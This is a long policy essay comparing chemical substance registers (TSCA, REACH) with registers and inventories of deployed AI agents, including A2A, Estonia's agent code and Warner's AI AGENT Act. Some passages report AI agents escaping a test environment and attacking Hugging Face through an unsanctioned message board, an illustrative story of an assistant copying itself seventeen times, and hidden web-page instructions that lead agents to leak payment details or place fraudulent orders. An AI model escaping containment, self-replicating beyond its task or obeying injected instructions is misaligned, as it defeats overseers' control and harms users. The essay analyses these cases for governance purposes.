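# What chemical substance registries teach about inventorying deployed AI agents

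## Chemical inventories and AI agents: the background

A chemical register is an official list of the industrial substances that companies make, import or use in a country, with some facts about each. The United States compiled its national list in the late 1970s. It then served as the model for lists in the European Union, Canada and Japan, according to *Toxic Substances* (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016), a short history from the alumni association of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

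Governments and companies now face a similar job with AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, with limited human direction. Agents already write code, answer customers and process documents for businesses, and nobody has a full list of them. Chemical registers have existed for almost fifty years, and their record, including the failures, is perhaps the longest we have of trying to list a large and growing class of products already in wide use.

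### Listing, registration, licensing and approval

A register is an official or organisational list of things in use, with facts about each. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registers for the most capable AI models and starts from the simplest precedent, the register of companies. A company that registers must name someone to accept legal papers on its behalf, so anyone with a claim against the company knows where to send it. Registers for riskier things, such as drugs, medical devices and nuclear sources, require much more, but they also link each thing to someone responsible for it.

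Four terms run together in this area, and the differences matter later.

*Listing* is the weakest of the four. A thing is listed because it exists, and being listed is not evidence that it is safe. *Registration* requires a responsible party to identify itself and file set information, sometimes before it may start. A *licence* is an authority's permission for a particular person or company to carry on an activity, usually with conditions, and the authority can take it away. *Approval* is an authority's judgement on the thing itself, made after examining the evidence. A car involves the last three. Its number plate comes from registration, its driver holds a licence, and its manufacturer needed approval for the design before selling it.

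McKernon and colleagues want their register free of licensing requirements and mandatory standards, so that developers mostly report what they already know. They would also require other businesses to use only registered models. A developer that failed to register would therefore lose its customers, which is much of the effect of losing a licence. Even when a register's requirements are light, the penalty for not registering does much to determine how burdensome it feels to those on it.

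### TSCA and REACH

The US Congress' *Toxic Substances Control Act* (TSCA), which the EPA administers, became law on 11 October 1976. EPA's *About the TSCA Chemical Substance Inventory* explains that the agency must compile, keep current and publish a list of every substance that companies make, process or import for uses the act covers. A substance on this TSCA Inventory (about 62,000 of them in the 1982 edition) counts as "existing". Any other substance counts as "new", and a company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before making it. EPA's *Basic Information for the Review of New Chemicals* describes the review that follows as a "gatekeeper", which can attach conditions to a new chemical, up to a ban on production. The act's statement of policy made manufacturers and processors responsible for producing the evidence. However, its section on testing let the EPA require tests only after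 finding that existing data were insufficient, that testing was necessary, and that the substance either might present an unreasonable risk or reached people or the environment in substantial quantities. Auer and colleagues recall that notices for new chemicals did not have to include test data either. The EPA therefore needed some information about a chemical before it could require anyone to produce more. Bergeson and Engler (2026), in *TSCA Chemical Safety*, describe the original act as clear about its goals but lacking any mandate to achieve them. Congress revised it in 2016 through the Lautenberg Act, and the amended text lets the EPA demand many tests by direct order, without first writing a regulation.

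The European Union's present law, passed thirty years after TSCA, puts the burden of producing evidence on companies. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006) is known as REACH, for the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. It also created the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which runs the register from Helsinki. Under REACH, a company that makes or imports one tonne or more of a substance a year must register it, unless an exemption applies. ECHA's *Guidance on registration* (2021) explains that the company must collect or generate data on the substance, assess its risks, work out how to control them, and submit all of this in a dossier. Companies with the same substance share certain data and file jointly, which saves money and reduces animal testing. A company needs a registration number before it may make, import or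 sell the substance, although substances already on the market had staged deadlines. The number shows that the dossier passed a completeness check, not that ECHA has approved the substance, and the company remains responsible for the risks. REACH requires approval only for a smaller group, the substances of high concern, whose users need a separate authorisation.

### What an AI agent is

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop. The model plans how to make progress on a task. Surrounding software turns the plan into an action, such as a database query or an email, and feeds the result back to the model, which then plans again. A chatbot that answers a question and stops has no such loop. An agent can try one approach and, if that fails, try another. This makes agents useful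 to businesses but also makes their behaviour hard to describe in advance.

Suppose a fictional furniture maker called Norvale uses an agent to buy parts. The agent watches stock levels, asks suppliers for quotes, compares them and places orders. It can place orders of up to €5,000 by itself and sends larger ones to a human buyer. Four terms refer to different parts of this arrangement.

| Term | Meaning | At Norvale |
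|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained AI system that does the planning | A general-purpose language model that Norvale rents from an AI developer |
| Deployment | One agent configuration (model, instructions, tools, permissions) put to use by an identified operator | The purchasing agent as Norvale has set it up, with its buying policy, its access to stock records, email and the ordering system, and its €5,000 limit |
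| Instance | One running copy of a deployment, which may last seconds or months | The copy that spends eleven minutes on a Tuesday collecting quotes for hinges |
| Operator | The person or organisation that runs an agent and answers for it | Norvale |

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, make nearly the same distinctions, and warn that confusing the levels leads to solutions that do not fit the problem. If Norvale uses the same model to answer customer complaints, it has one model and two deployments. The complaints agent cannot spend any money, but someone who looked only at the model would treat the two deployments as the same thing. Counting instances would create the opposite problem, since one configuration can run as thousands of copies at once. Otsuka and colleagues also treat delegated authority, meaning what somebody has authorised the agent to do on their behalf,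 as a separate kind of identity. The table includes it in a deployment's permissions.

The split also means that the developer knows how it trained the model but may not know that Norvale has connected it to a payment system, and that Norvale knows very little about the training.

### Starting late

Chemical regulators had to start with chemicals that were already in use. Before TSCA, Auer and colleagues write, there was "not even a list of the chemicals made and used in America", and little or no knowledge of what thousands of them did to health or the environment. Manufacturers had put polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) into electrical transformers for over forty years while the chemicals made their way into fish. Manufacturers held most of the knowledge that did exist, and they had reasons not to share it. Auer and colleagues give the example of vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver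 cancer in workers. Concern that manufacturers had been slow to disclose such dangers led to TSCA's requirement to report substantial risks immediately. Creager writes in *To Test or Not to Test* that even after the act passed, companies routinely used the EPA's duty to protect confidential business information to keep health data from the public.

Inventories of AI agents are also starting late, though by years rather than decades. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten specialists in AI governance at large companies and drew on a survey of 370 executives. They found that at some companies, staff without technical training had created thousands of agents with simple building tools, and nobody had kept track of them. Almost all the specialists wanted first an inventory showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are still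 active. The disorder may be overstated, since ten interviews is a small number and both researchers work for Credo AI, an AI governance company. But figures that Otsuka and colleagues collect also suggest that agents are poorly tracked. Only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as separate identities in their systems, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared access keys and the rest let them use the credentials of human staff. Where keys are shared, the record of an order might show that someone with the purchasing department's key placed it, but not which agent did, or whether it was an agent at all.

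This makes agents harder to inventory than chemicals in at least one way. Chemical manufacturers nearly always knew what they were making, and the EPA's difficulty was getting them to report it. Some operators of agents would first have to find out what they are running. There may also be far more operators than chemical manufacturers, because running an agent takes no factory and little expertise.

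### Where substances and agents differ

TSCA defines a chemical substance by its "particular molecular identity", and toluene from one plant is, impurities aside, the same as toluene from any other. A test on one sample therefore provides information about all of it, and a sound result from 1985 is still useful. An AI agent has no comparable fixed identity. Within seconds, Norvale can rewrite the buying policy, switch to another model, or copy the whole deployment to a subsidiary and delete the original. Even if Norvale changes nothing, Otsuka and colleagues point out, the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so proof of an agent's identity does not establish how it will behave.

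AI agents are also hard to inventory because they can be copied and deleted. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with a story in which a householder lets an AI assistant improve the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household's traffic has been running over a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the route. The paper distinguishes two tasks. "Thin" identification ties each action to a human principal, the person or organisation behind the agent. "Thick" identification sorts the agents themselves into distinct, lasting units with stable goals. The paper argues that law will need both, since humans will not always be able to control what their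 agents do. A register of deployments and their operators helps with thin identification but would do little for thick identification, and nothing in the chemical record suggests how it could do more.

Chemicals and AI agents are more alike in how their risks arise than in how they are identified. The amended TSCA uses the term "conditions of use" for the circumstances in which people make, use and dispose of a substance, because a solvent poses different risks in a sealed plant than in a household paint stripper. Similarly, a model that can read a stock list poses different risks from the same model with a payment account.

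Agents should be easier to oversee than chemicals in two respects. First, they work through software, so they can leave a trace, which Reid and colleagues define as the recorded sequence of an agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and observations. PCBs left no such record as they moved from transformers into fish. Second, an operator can suspend an agent remotely by revoking its credentials, but nobody can recall a persistent chemical once it has reached a river. Both advantages require preparation. Traces exist only where an operator keeps them, and when several agents act in a chain, investigators may have to reconstruct the sequence afterwards. Elsayed and Jones's interviewees also feared agents that keep running with no clear human owner to switch them off. If a register named the operator, a regulator would at least know whom to contact.

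### Earlier comparisons

Very little published work compares chemical registers with AI, and what exists concerns systems other than agents. The most direct attempt is a 2020 blog post framed as a thought experiment, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation*. It applies the REACH principle of "no data no market" to AI and asks what would happen if companies had to register uses such as facial recognition and autonomous vehicles, test them by agreed protocols, and share data and costs as chemical companies do. The post acknowledges weak points in the comparison, including that chemical safety data raise few privacy problems and that AI systems may have too little in common for shared data to save much. It predates the current generation of agents. McKernon and colleagues also cite REACH, in a paragraph, as one of several precedents, but their subject is models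 before release.

Writers on agents have mostly looked to company law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses agent identifiers comparable to business registrations, and proposes also tying each agent to an identified legal person and to the documents that define its authority. It notes that the EU's existing register of high-risk AI systems probably misses most agents. Arbel and colleagues propose a new type of corporation with human owners and AI managers. Company law is a natural place to look when asking who is responsible for an agent, but a corporation comes into being by registering, so a company register does not start with a backlog of unlisted corporations. Chemical regulators started with tens of thousands of unlisted substances already in use, and agent regulators will likewise start with many unlisted agents. No published study appears to have worked through what the chemical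 experience implies for agents, so the comparison from here on is original analysis.

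## Deciding what an agent register is for

Before listing the agents already in use, somebody has to decide who will use the list. For example, five parties might look for Norvale's purchasing agent on a register. A supplier wants its sales software to find the agent and send it offers. A bank has received an odd payment order and wants to know who is responsible for it. An online marketplace wants to admit only agents from vetted providers. Norvale's head of security wants to know what the company is running. A ministry official wants to know how many agents in the country can spend money.

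All five might ask for "an agent register", but one list would serve them badly. The supplier's software needs a web address, a description of what the agent can do and a way to log in. It does not need the human buyer's name, and Norvale would rather suppliers did not learn that the agent can spend €5,000 without asking anyone. The ministry official wants to know about that spending authority. The bank needs a lasting link from the payment order to Norvale, with the limits of the agent's authority and the date that authority expires. The marketplace mostly needs to know which standards the company that supplies the agent has met, who checked, and whether the company's status is still valid. The head of security needs the most detail (owner, credentials, tools, permissions, last activity), and needs it for unapproved agents as well as approved ones.

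Each kind of register needs different duties as well as different entries. Norvale will keep a public address up to date without any law, because it loses offers if the address is wrong. A link between agent and operator works only if the operator attaches an identifier to each request and the bank checks it. Vetting needs an inspector and a way to remove providers that fail. An internal list needs an employer willing to make staff report what they have built. The official's list is the hardest to fill because operators gain nothing by appearing on it, so it needs a legal duty to file and some way to find operators that don't.

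Chemical regulators partly avoided this problem because the TSCA Inventory was useful to manufacturers as well as to the EPA. The EPA could use it to see which substances were in use, and listed substances did not have to go through the review of new chemicals, so manufacturers had good reason to get their products listed. Most of the agent registers that exist or that legislators have proposed also offer something in return for registering. They will therefore mostly list people who want what is offered, which is enough for the register's own purpose but makes it a poor basis for counting anything else.

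### Registers that software companies have built

Software companies built the agent registers already in operation, mainly so that programs could find each other. Google released the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, in 2025 to let agents from different makers pass work to one another. Under its specification, an operator whose agent accepts requests publishes an "agent card", a small file at a standard web address. The card gives the agent's name, provider and skills, where to send requests, and how to log in. Any program that knows the operator's web domain can fetch the card. The protocol sets up no central list, so anyone who wants a directory has to assemble one.

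Only agents that receive requests need a card. A supplier's sales agent would need one so that customers can find it. Norvale's purchasing agent, which in this example is the one spending money, sends requests to suppliers, so it could work through A2A without publishing a card. A directory of agent cards would therefore leave out purchasing agents like Norvale's.

The official registry for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data, is further still from a list of agents. It lists the servers through which a model reaches a tool, such as a calendar or a database. Publishers must prove that they control the account or web domain under which they list a server, which guards against impostors. But a listed server may have ten thousand agents using it or none, and the registry takes only publicly available servers, so the private connection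 to Norvale's stock records would not appear. NANDA, a project that began at MIT, does aim to list agents. Its researchers propose an index in which a very short record for each agent points to a longer, signed document describing the agent's abilities and addresses. The short records keep the index small enough to search quickly, and the longer document can change without a change to the index. The index would still list only agents whose operators want others to find them.

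Companies' own registers start with access control. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID puts agents in the directory where a company keeps its staff accounts. Each agent gets its own identity, permissions an administrator can set, and a human sponsor responsible for it. Amazon's AWS Agent Registry is a catalogue where a company's teams can record and look up the agents and tools they have built, partly to avoid duplicating work across departments. For Norvale, either would be more useful than any public list. With its own identity, the purchasing agent would no longer be hidden behind a shared key.

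A directory of this kind covers only the agents that pass through it. It misses an agent that an employee runs on a laptop with a personal subscription and a colleague's password. Elsayed and Jones's interviewees were worried about such agents. Lawyers have started to recommend a wider search. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, advises in-house counsel to inventory all agentic tools, credentials and network access in the organisation. Credentials and network access belong on that list because they can reveal an unreported agent. For example, a key in use at three in the morning suggests that some software has it.

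### Estonia's agent code

The Estonian government has gone furthest towards a public register that ties agents to people. In June 2026 it announced that Estonia would be the first country to give AI agents personal ID numbers (Stan, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*, 2026). Prime Minister Kristen Michal approved the plan the same week. Each "AI ID code" would carry limited powers, because people who want an AI assistant to act for them must often give it complete access to their accounts, files and financial systems (The News International, *How Estonia plans to control AI agents through digital identities*, 2026). The government presented the codes as helping companies as well as individuals (Euronews, *Estonia creates AI ‘ID codes’ to govern autonomous agents*, 2026).

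*Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026), a personal essay by a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, argues that Estonia's plan was much more modest than the legal rights for software that some of the coverage suggested were coming. Every Estonian resident has an eleven-digit personal code, which Ilves compares to an address rather than a lock. State registers, banks and pharmacies all file their records under it. The code isn't secret, and it appears on invoices and class lists. Knowing someone's code doesn't let a thief act in that person's name, because that also takes an identity card or its equivalent and the PINs.

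Estonians have built a system of delegation on top of the codes. An accountant files a company's taxes under her own identity, with rights that the company has granted her. The tax office's software can read a record of who granted the authority, who received it, what it covers and when it ends. If the owner gives the same work to an AI agent, the software can identify only the owner, not the agent or the limits of its authority.

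The design that Ilves described in August would fill the gap by giving the same person a second code. It would have the same format as the personal code but come from a visibly different series, perhaps starting with 9, and sit in a separate register. A person might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on a given day, and all of them could act through that one machine identity, each with its own mandate. Because the code would not belong to any particular agent, it would stay the same however often the owner changed the software.

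This is a sensible answer to the bank's problem. Agents change too quickly for a public register to follow, while people are fairly stable and Estonia already has a code for each of them. But it means giving up from the start on counting agents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50,000 Estonians took out a code and each ran between one and thirty agents. The register would hold 50,000 entries, and the number of agents could be anything from 50,000 to 1.5 million.

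By October the plan had shrunk. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises a report by the public broadcaster ERR, explains that the government had first meant to let both individuals and companies register, with several agents per person. Under the narrower draft, only individuals could register, with one agent each, and the government would see how that worked before going further. Norvale, as a company, could not have registered its purchasing agent. Ilves's design had one *identity* per person with many agents behind it, so "one agent each" is either a real change or a loose description of the same design.

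Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's e-government, criticized the draft in 11 pages of comments. It called the proposal incomplete, contradictory and inadequately prepared, warned that adopting it as written could be dangerous, and recommended that ministries withhold their approval. The State Chancellery was the only government body to approve the draft by the deadline, and no ministry did so. Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, told ERR that registering an agent does not make it secure. He said the agent would also need a way to prove its identity and to sign that was about as strong as a national ID card. If agents had weaker protection and users gave them broad authority, he said, the security of the whole system could fall.

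Ansper's objection follows from Ilves's account of the personal code. If the personal code is only an address, so is an agent code, and the protection has to come from whatever lets the agent prove that the code is its own. Ilves did expect agents to authenticate themselves, so the two may agree on where the plan should end up, but they differ on whether it is safe to issue the codes first. People could also mistake an agent code for a mark of approval, as they can a REACH registration number. That mistake could do harm faster with an agent than with a chemical, because a service might give the agent access because of its code.

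The economy and industry minister, Liina Vahtras, replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, not give AI agents identities of their own. One of her examples was an agent that buys a cheap flight with the user's credit card. This is a much smaller claim than the June announcement of ID numbers for agents, and easier to defend. But it does not really answer Ansper's point, because a service can only distinguish the person from the machine if the machine cannot impersonate the person.

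The cabinet went ahead anyway, and on 12 November 2026 it approved a bill to amend the Public Information Act so that people can register an agent code (Teige, 2026, *Estonia's Code for AI*). By then the code's official purpose had grown again. It should also ensure that what an agent does is safe, controllable and traceable to a particular person, according to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) in the Russian-language business paper Деловые ведомости. Supporters called the plan a bold step, and critics called it a PR stunt. The bill still needs a vote of the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, to become law.

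Under the October draft, people could register their agents, but nothing in it suggested they had to. An Estonian who gives an agent her own password could carry on as before, and the agent's actions would still appear to be hers to the services she uses. The register would then list only the careful users. That could change if banks and public services began to refuse agents without a code, but they would first need a way to detect those agents.

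### The AI AGENT Act

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has proposed a register for a different purpose, deciding whose agents may enter the largest online platforms. His AI AGENT Act would let consumers send an agent of their choice to shop, post or manage accounts for them, and would stop platforms from shutting out agents that compete with their own. His office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes one part of the act as a registry for "trusted AI agents" at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. The aims in the office's longer summary, *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), mostly concern competition and loyalty (users should be able to change agents freely, and agents should serve their users) and do not include counting agents.

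Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, after publishing a discussion draft in June. The U.S. Senate's record lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It has not become law. Bills lapse at the end of a Congress, and the current one ends in January 2027, so Warner would probably have to introduce it again.

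Under the bill, providers register rather than their agents, despite the office's description. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's account of S. 5051, providers register before their agents reach the platforms, and the FTC removes those that break the rules. The June discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) shows in detail how Warner meant this to work. It defines a provider as any entity that operates or offers one or more "custodial user agents", meaning software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf. A person who runs an agent only for herself is also a provider and would have to register. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

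The draft's entry requirements are light. The FTC could let providers register by self-attesting that they meet the terms. The FTC or a certification body it recognises would then evaluate the registration within 180 days, but nothing in the registration clause delays access until the evaluation is finished. The duties that come with registration are much heavier. An agent must protect the user's data, avoid favouring itself at the user's expense, follow the user's instructions and reasonable expectations, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It must keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request. It may not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. No contract or consent form can waive these duties.

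Certification is voluntary for providers, but it benefits them because the FTC would presume that a certified provider complies unless someone shows otherwise. A recognised body would publish standards at least as strict as the act's duties and periodically assess providers against them. To keep certifiers independent, the draft excludes any body that a single provider or platform owns or controls, or that gets most of its revenue from one. It does not exclude a body that gets all its revenue from providers as a group, so a certifier might still hesitate to become known as stricter than others.

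The FTC could deregister a provider if it or its agents violate the duties. An agent whose provider has not registered is not entitled to enter a platform, but under the draft the platform "may revoke or deny access" and is not required to, so platforms do most of the enforcement. A platform that turns an agent away for failing the platform's privacy or security standards must report its reasons to the FTC, and the provider can appeal. Each affected user counts as a separate violation, so fines could be very large for a popular agent.

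Unregistered agents may also be able to reach a platform through the user's own browser. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not deal with agents that take over the browser and use the platform as though they were the user. Browser agents already work this way. The bill creates a separate access route for agents, with checks, and leaves user access unchanged. If the separate route brings fees or delays, some providers will presumably keep using the browser, and their agents will be missing from the register and hard to tell from human customers.

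The system for admitting agents to platforms is itself unfinished. The draft gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days after enactment to identify or develop open standards, including one for verifying an agent's identity and registration status. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* said that the June draft's prerequisites were not yet in place. Estonia's difficulty also applies here, because a platform cannot use a list to admit agents until it can check that an agent really comes from a provider on the list.

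The number of entries in the register would not show how many agents are deployed. CyberScoop described the June draft as establishing a list of providers, and the draft does not require providers to list their agents individually. A company with agents for ten million customers would make one entry, as would a retired engineer with one shopping agent at home. Norvale's orders to hinge makers would fall outside the register because hinge makers have fewer than 50 million customers.

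An incident that Warner cited in support of the bill makes the gap clearer. In July 2026 a swarm of agents broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 21 July, the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them carried out the attack.

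Davis Wright Tremaine takes the incident as support for FTC registration, among other parts of the bill. That seems to overstate the case for the register. No user had authorised these agents to visit a platform, so they were not custodial user agents as the draft defines them. If OpenAI had registered as a provider of shopping agents, its entry would have been the same before and after the attack. Secure authentication and the right to cut off malicious agents could well have helped Hugging Face, but these measures control access to a platform and don't depend on a full list of agents.

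### Registers of models and developers

Other schemes register AI models or the companies that make them. The national register proposed by McKernon and colleagues would list the most capable models, and their developers would file the entries. New York's register, under the state's RAISE Act, lists large frontier developers. Both suit a government worried about what a handful of developers may release next, and both are far easier to complete than a list of agents because the developers are few and well known.

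Neither would include Norvale. The developer of the model behind the purchasing agent would appear once, whether its customers had built five agents on the model or five million. This is like registering refineries, which is a reasonable start if the danger lies in what they produce, but it leaves out what happens to the solvent after it is sold.

A register of models could still be useful alongside a list of deployments. Suppose researchers find that a widely used model will reveal payment details if a web page contains a certain hidden instruction. The model register identifies the developer, who can work on a fix. But finding the companies that have connected the model to a payment account, and ought to switch it off immediately, requires a deployment list that records the model each deployment runs on.

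### Whether any of these is a census

A census of deployed agents would need an entry for each deployment in its scope, a filing duty on every operator, and an estimate of how many operators had failed to file. None of these registers has all three, and most have none. The EU's database of high-risk AI systems is an official list backed by a legal duty, but it includes systems based on the risk of their use. It would be a mistake to quote the number of agent cards, Estonian codes or FTC registrations as the number of agents in use. Nobody could say how large the error was, because the entries stand for different things and none of the lists shows how many agents are missing.

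Combining the lists would not help much. A sales agent might have an agent card, an identity in its operator's Microsoft directory and a registered provider, and so appear three times under three names. The combined list would still omit the laptop agent with the borrowed password.

For many purposes, no one needs a census of agents. The bank can trace its payment order with a good system of mandates, and the marketplace can protect itself with a list of vetted providers, even if neither knows how many agents exist. A central list of what every company's agents can do would also be expensive to keep, unwelcome to the companies and attractive to thieves. A government that only wants someone to hold responsible should probably build something like Estonia's code, but with security in place first.

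It fails for questions about the whole population. Without a count, or at least a decent estimate, nobody can tell how many agents can move money without a human's approval, how many hospitals depend on the same model, or whether a rise in reported incidents means worse agents or simply more of them. The EPA was in the same position with chemicals in 1976.

If a government does want that view, companies' own inventories look like the best source. Of the lists discussed here, only they would put the purchasing agent, its permissions and its €5,000 limit in one entry, and companies have their own reasons to keep them. An authority could require operators to file a short extract. But many operators do not yet have an inventory, so a filing duty imposed now would produce a good deal of guesswork.

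| Purpose | Examples | Who registers | Compulsory? | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help software find agents and tools | A2A agent cards, MCP registry, NANDA's index | Operators and publishers who want to be found | No | Agents that only send requests; private agents and tools |
| Tie agents to a responsible person | Estonia's agent code (a bill) | Individuals, at first with one agent each | No, in the October draft | How many agents act under a code; companies' agents |
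| Certify trusted providers | AI AGENT Act (a bill) | Providers, including people who run their own agent | Only for entry through the platforms' interfaces for agents | How many agents a provider has; agents that use the customer's browser |
| Give a company a list of its own agents | Microsoft Entra Agent ID, AWS Agent Registry | The company's staff and administrators | By company policy | Agents that staff run outside the company's systems; other companies' agents |
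| Watch the makers of the most capable models | McKernon and colleagues' proposal, New York's registration | Developers | Yes, for those in scope | Who has deployed a model, and with which tools |
| Give an authority a view of all deployed agents | None yet | Every operator in scope | It would have to be | Operators that do not file, unless someone estimates their number |

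## Defining what counts as one entry

A company can list its agents only if it knows what counts as one agent. Suppose Norvale moves its purchasing agent to a newer model, rewrites the buying policy and then copies the whole setup for a second department. The head of purchasing might say Norvale still has one agent. The head of security, who manages two sets of credentials, would say two, and an auditor who counts every version separately would say four. Each answer is reasonable, so the authority that runs a register has to choose one way of counting and explain it to operators.

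Chemical regulators also had to decide what counts as one entry, because no two factories make exactly the same material. Some of their rules suit agents better than one might expect.

### When two materials are the same substance

Most chemical lists use CAS numbers. The Chemical Abstracts Service, a division of the American Chemical Society, gives each substance it catalogues a number of up to ten digits, such as 7758-98-7 for copper sulphate. The digits carry no information about structure or hazard, but the last one catches typing errors. It should match the final digit of the total obtained by multiplying the other digits by 1, 2, 3 and so on, starting from the right, and adding the results. For copper sulphate the total is 147, so the last digit is 7. A substance with a dozen trade names has one CAS number, which makes the numbers useful for searching. The service also issues systematic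 names, and a company that wants EPA to check whether a substance is on the TSCA Inventory has to supply that name.

A chemical with its own CAS number is not always a separate substance in law. Blue copper sulphate crystals, which contain water, have their own number (7758-99-8), but under ECHA's *Guidance for identification and naming of substances under REACH and CLP* (2023), a registration of the dry form covers them. Sodium benzoate and potassium benzoate, however, need separate registrations.

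For materials of known composition, ECHA mostly relies on an 80 per cent rule. If one constituent makes up at least 80 per cent of the weight, the substance takes that constituent's name and nearly everything else counts as impurity. A liquid with 91 per cent m-xylene and 5 per cent o-xylene is therefore m-xylene, whether a company sells it as a technical or an analytical grade. If several constituents each make up between 10 and 80 per cent, the substance is a "reaction mass" of them all. Some products vary in purity from below 80 per cent to above it, such as zolimidine, which ranges from 74 to 86 per cent in one of ECHA's guidance examples. ECHA advises going by the typical value in that case. The 80 per cent figure is a convention, and companies may depart from it if they can justify doing so.

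Many industrial materials have no fixed composition. Regulators call them UVCBs, for substances of unknown or variable composition, complex reaction products and biological materials. EPA's *Chemical Substances of Unknown or Variable Composition, Complex Reaction Products* explains that no unique structure or molecular formula can represent them. Keller and Heckman (2023), an American law firm, cite tall-oil pitch, a residue from processing wood pulp, as an example. Since nobody can list everything in such a material, ECHA identifies many UVCBs by their source and manufacturing process, so glycerides from sunflower oil and from soya are different substances. A significant change of source or process will probably create a new substance, unless the companies can show that the same hazard data still apply.

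Chemical registries identify toluene by its molecular structure, but they identify tall-oil pitch by its source and how it is made, because its composition varies. An AI agent is more like tall-oil pitch. Nobody can write down everything it will do, but its operator can record the model, instructions and tools that went into it.

The choice of name can also save a company money, because a substance already on TSCA's list avoids the review of new chemicals. Keller and Heckman warn that manufacturers and importers are strictly liable for the name they use, so an honest mistake is no defence. They add that the correct name might have a "better" TSCA status. Operators of agents would have a similar reason to describe a large change as a small one.

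### One substance, one registration

REACH requires companies with the same substance to register it together, which adds a step that TSCA's list did not need. Before registering, a company must ask ECHA whether anyone has already registered the substance. The companies then agree on a "substance identity profile", which gives the name, the constituents with their permitted ranges and, for many UVCBs, the source and process. A lead company files the shared hazard data, and each company reports its own composition separately.

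The profile sets the boundary of the substance, and ECHA requires the shared data to cover everything within it. A wider profile allows more companies to register together but requires more data. If the companies find that their data do not represent everything within the profile, they may have to split the group and register two substances.

One of the guidance's examples shows how far this can relax the 80 per cent rule. A manufacturer sells a fragrance ingredient in three qualities, with 80–85, 65–75 and 50–60 per cent of the same main constituent. Applied strictly, the rule would make the first quality a different substance from the other two. ECHA accepts a single registration because all three have the same hazard classification, have similar uses and are covered by the test data. ECHA told companies in a presentation that the criteria for sameness must be proportionate to the aims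 of identifying hazards and assessing risks. Two materials therefore count as the same if treating them that way does not mislead anyone about the danger.

### Entries that are too broad or too narrow

A broad definition can hide a dangerous variant. Quartz, cristobalite and amorphous silica are all silica, but their hazards may differ, so ECHA wants any joint registration to list each form and provide data that address it. Some entries on the EU's older list of existing substances are so loosely worded that they could cover several substances. Particle size raises the same problem. TSCA defines a substance by its molecular identity, which a coarse powder shares with nanoparticles of the same material. EPA kept to molecular identity in the general approach to nanoscale substances it adopted in 2008, so small size alone does not make a listed substance new.

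Narrow definitions or inconsistent names split one substance across several entries. ECHA's computer system automatically gives a "list number" to any substance that a company files without an official number. Two companies that use different names for the same substance can therefore receive two numbers, and ECHA has never checked the vast majority of these identifications. A count of list numbers would overstate the number of substances, and someone who looked up one number might miss a study filed under the other.

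Mistakes about identity can also make good evidence worthless. In *REACH Compliance*, Springer, Herrmann and colleagues (2015) assessed 1,814 dossiers for substances registered at 1,000 tonnes a year or more. One of the two frequent reasons for judging a dossier non-compliant was that the test material did not match the registered substance. The laboratory may have done such a study well, but on a different substance. According to the trade magazine Chemical Industry Journal, ECHA called unclear identification "a frequent shortcoming" in its feedback on the first two rounds of registration.

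The same mistake is easy to make with agents. Norvale might commission a security test in March, change the agent's model in June, and still have the March result on file in December. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype registry for sharing agents that ties each piece of evidence to one version of an agent. With such a record, Norvale could tell that the March test covered a different version, but not whether the difference matters.

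### What each level shows an investigator

Suppose Norvale's agent orders €4,800 of hinges from a supplier that turns out not to exist. What an investigator can learn from a register depends on what each entry represents.

An entry for the model, as in the registers of models and developers, would not lead to Norvale. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that every agent built on the same release has the same model hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights, so the hash can group agents but cannot tell them apart. Laws about models have a similar gap. Arbel and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires developers to assess whether a model might evade human control but does not specify how to attribute the evasion when the model runs as millions of instances.

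If Norvale had bought its purchasing agent ready-made, an entry for the product would lead to the vendor and the standard tools. The vendor could warn its other customers about the fake supplier. But the entry would not include Norvale's €5,000 limit or anything else Norvale had changed.

An entry for the deployment gives the investigator most of the missing information. It lists the operator, the permissions, the model in use and someone who can switch the agent off. But it cannot show which of that day's runs placed the order. That requires a record of the instance, which might show that the agent had read a web page with a hidden instruction two minutes before placing the order.

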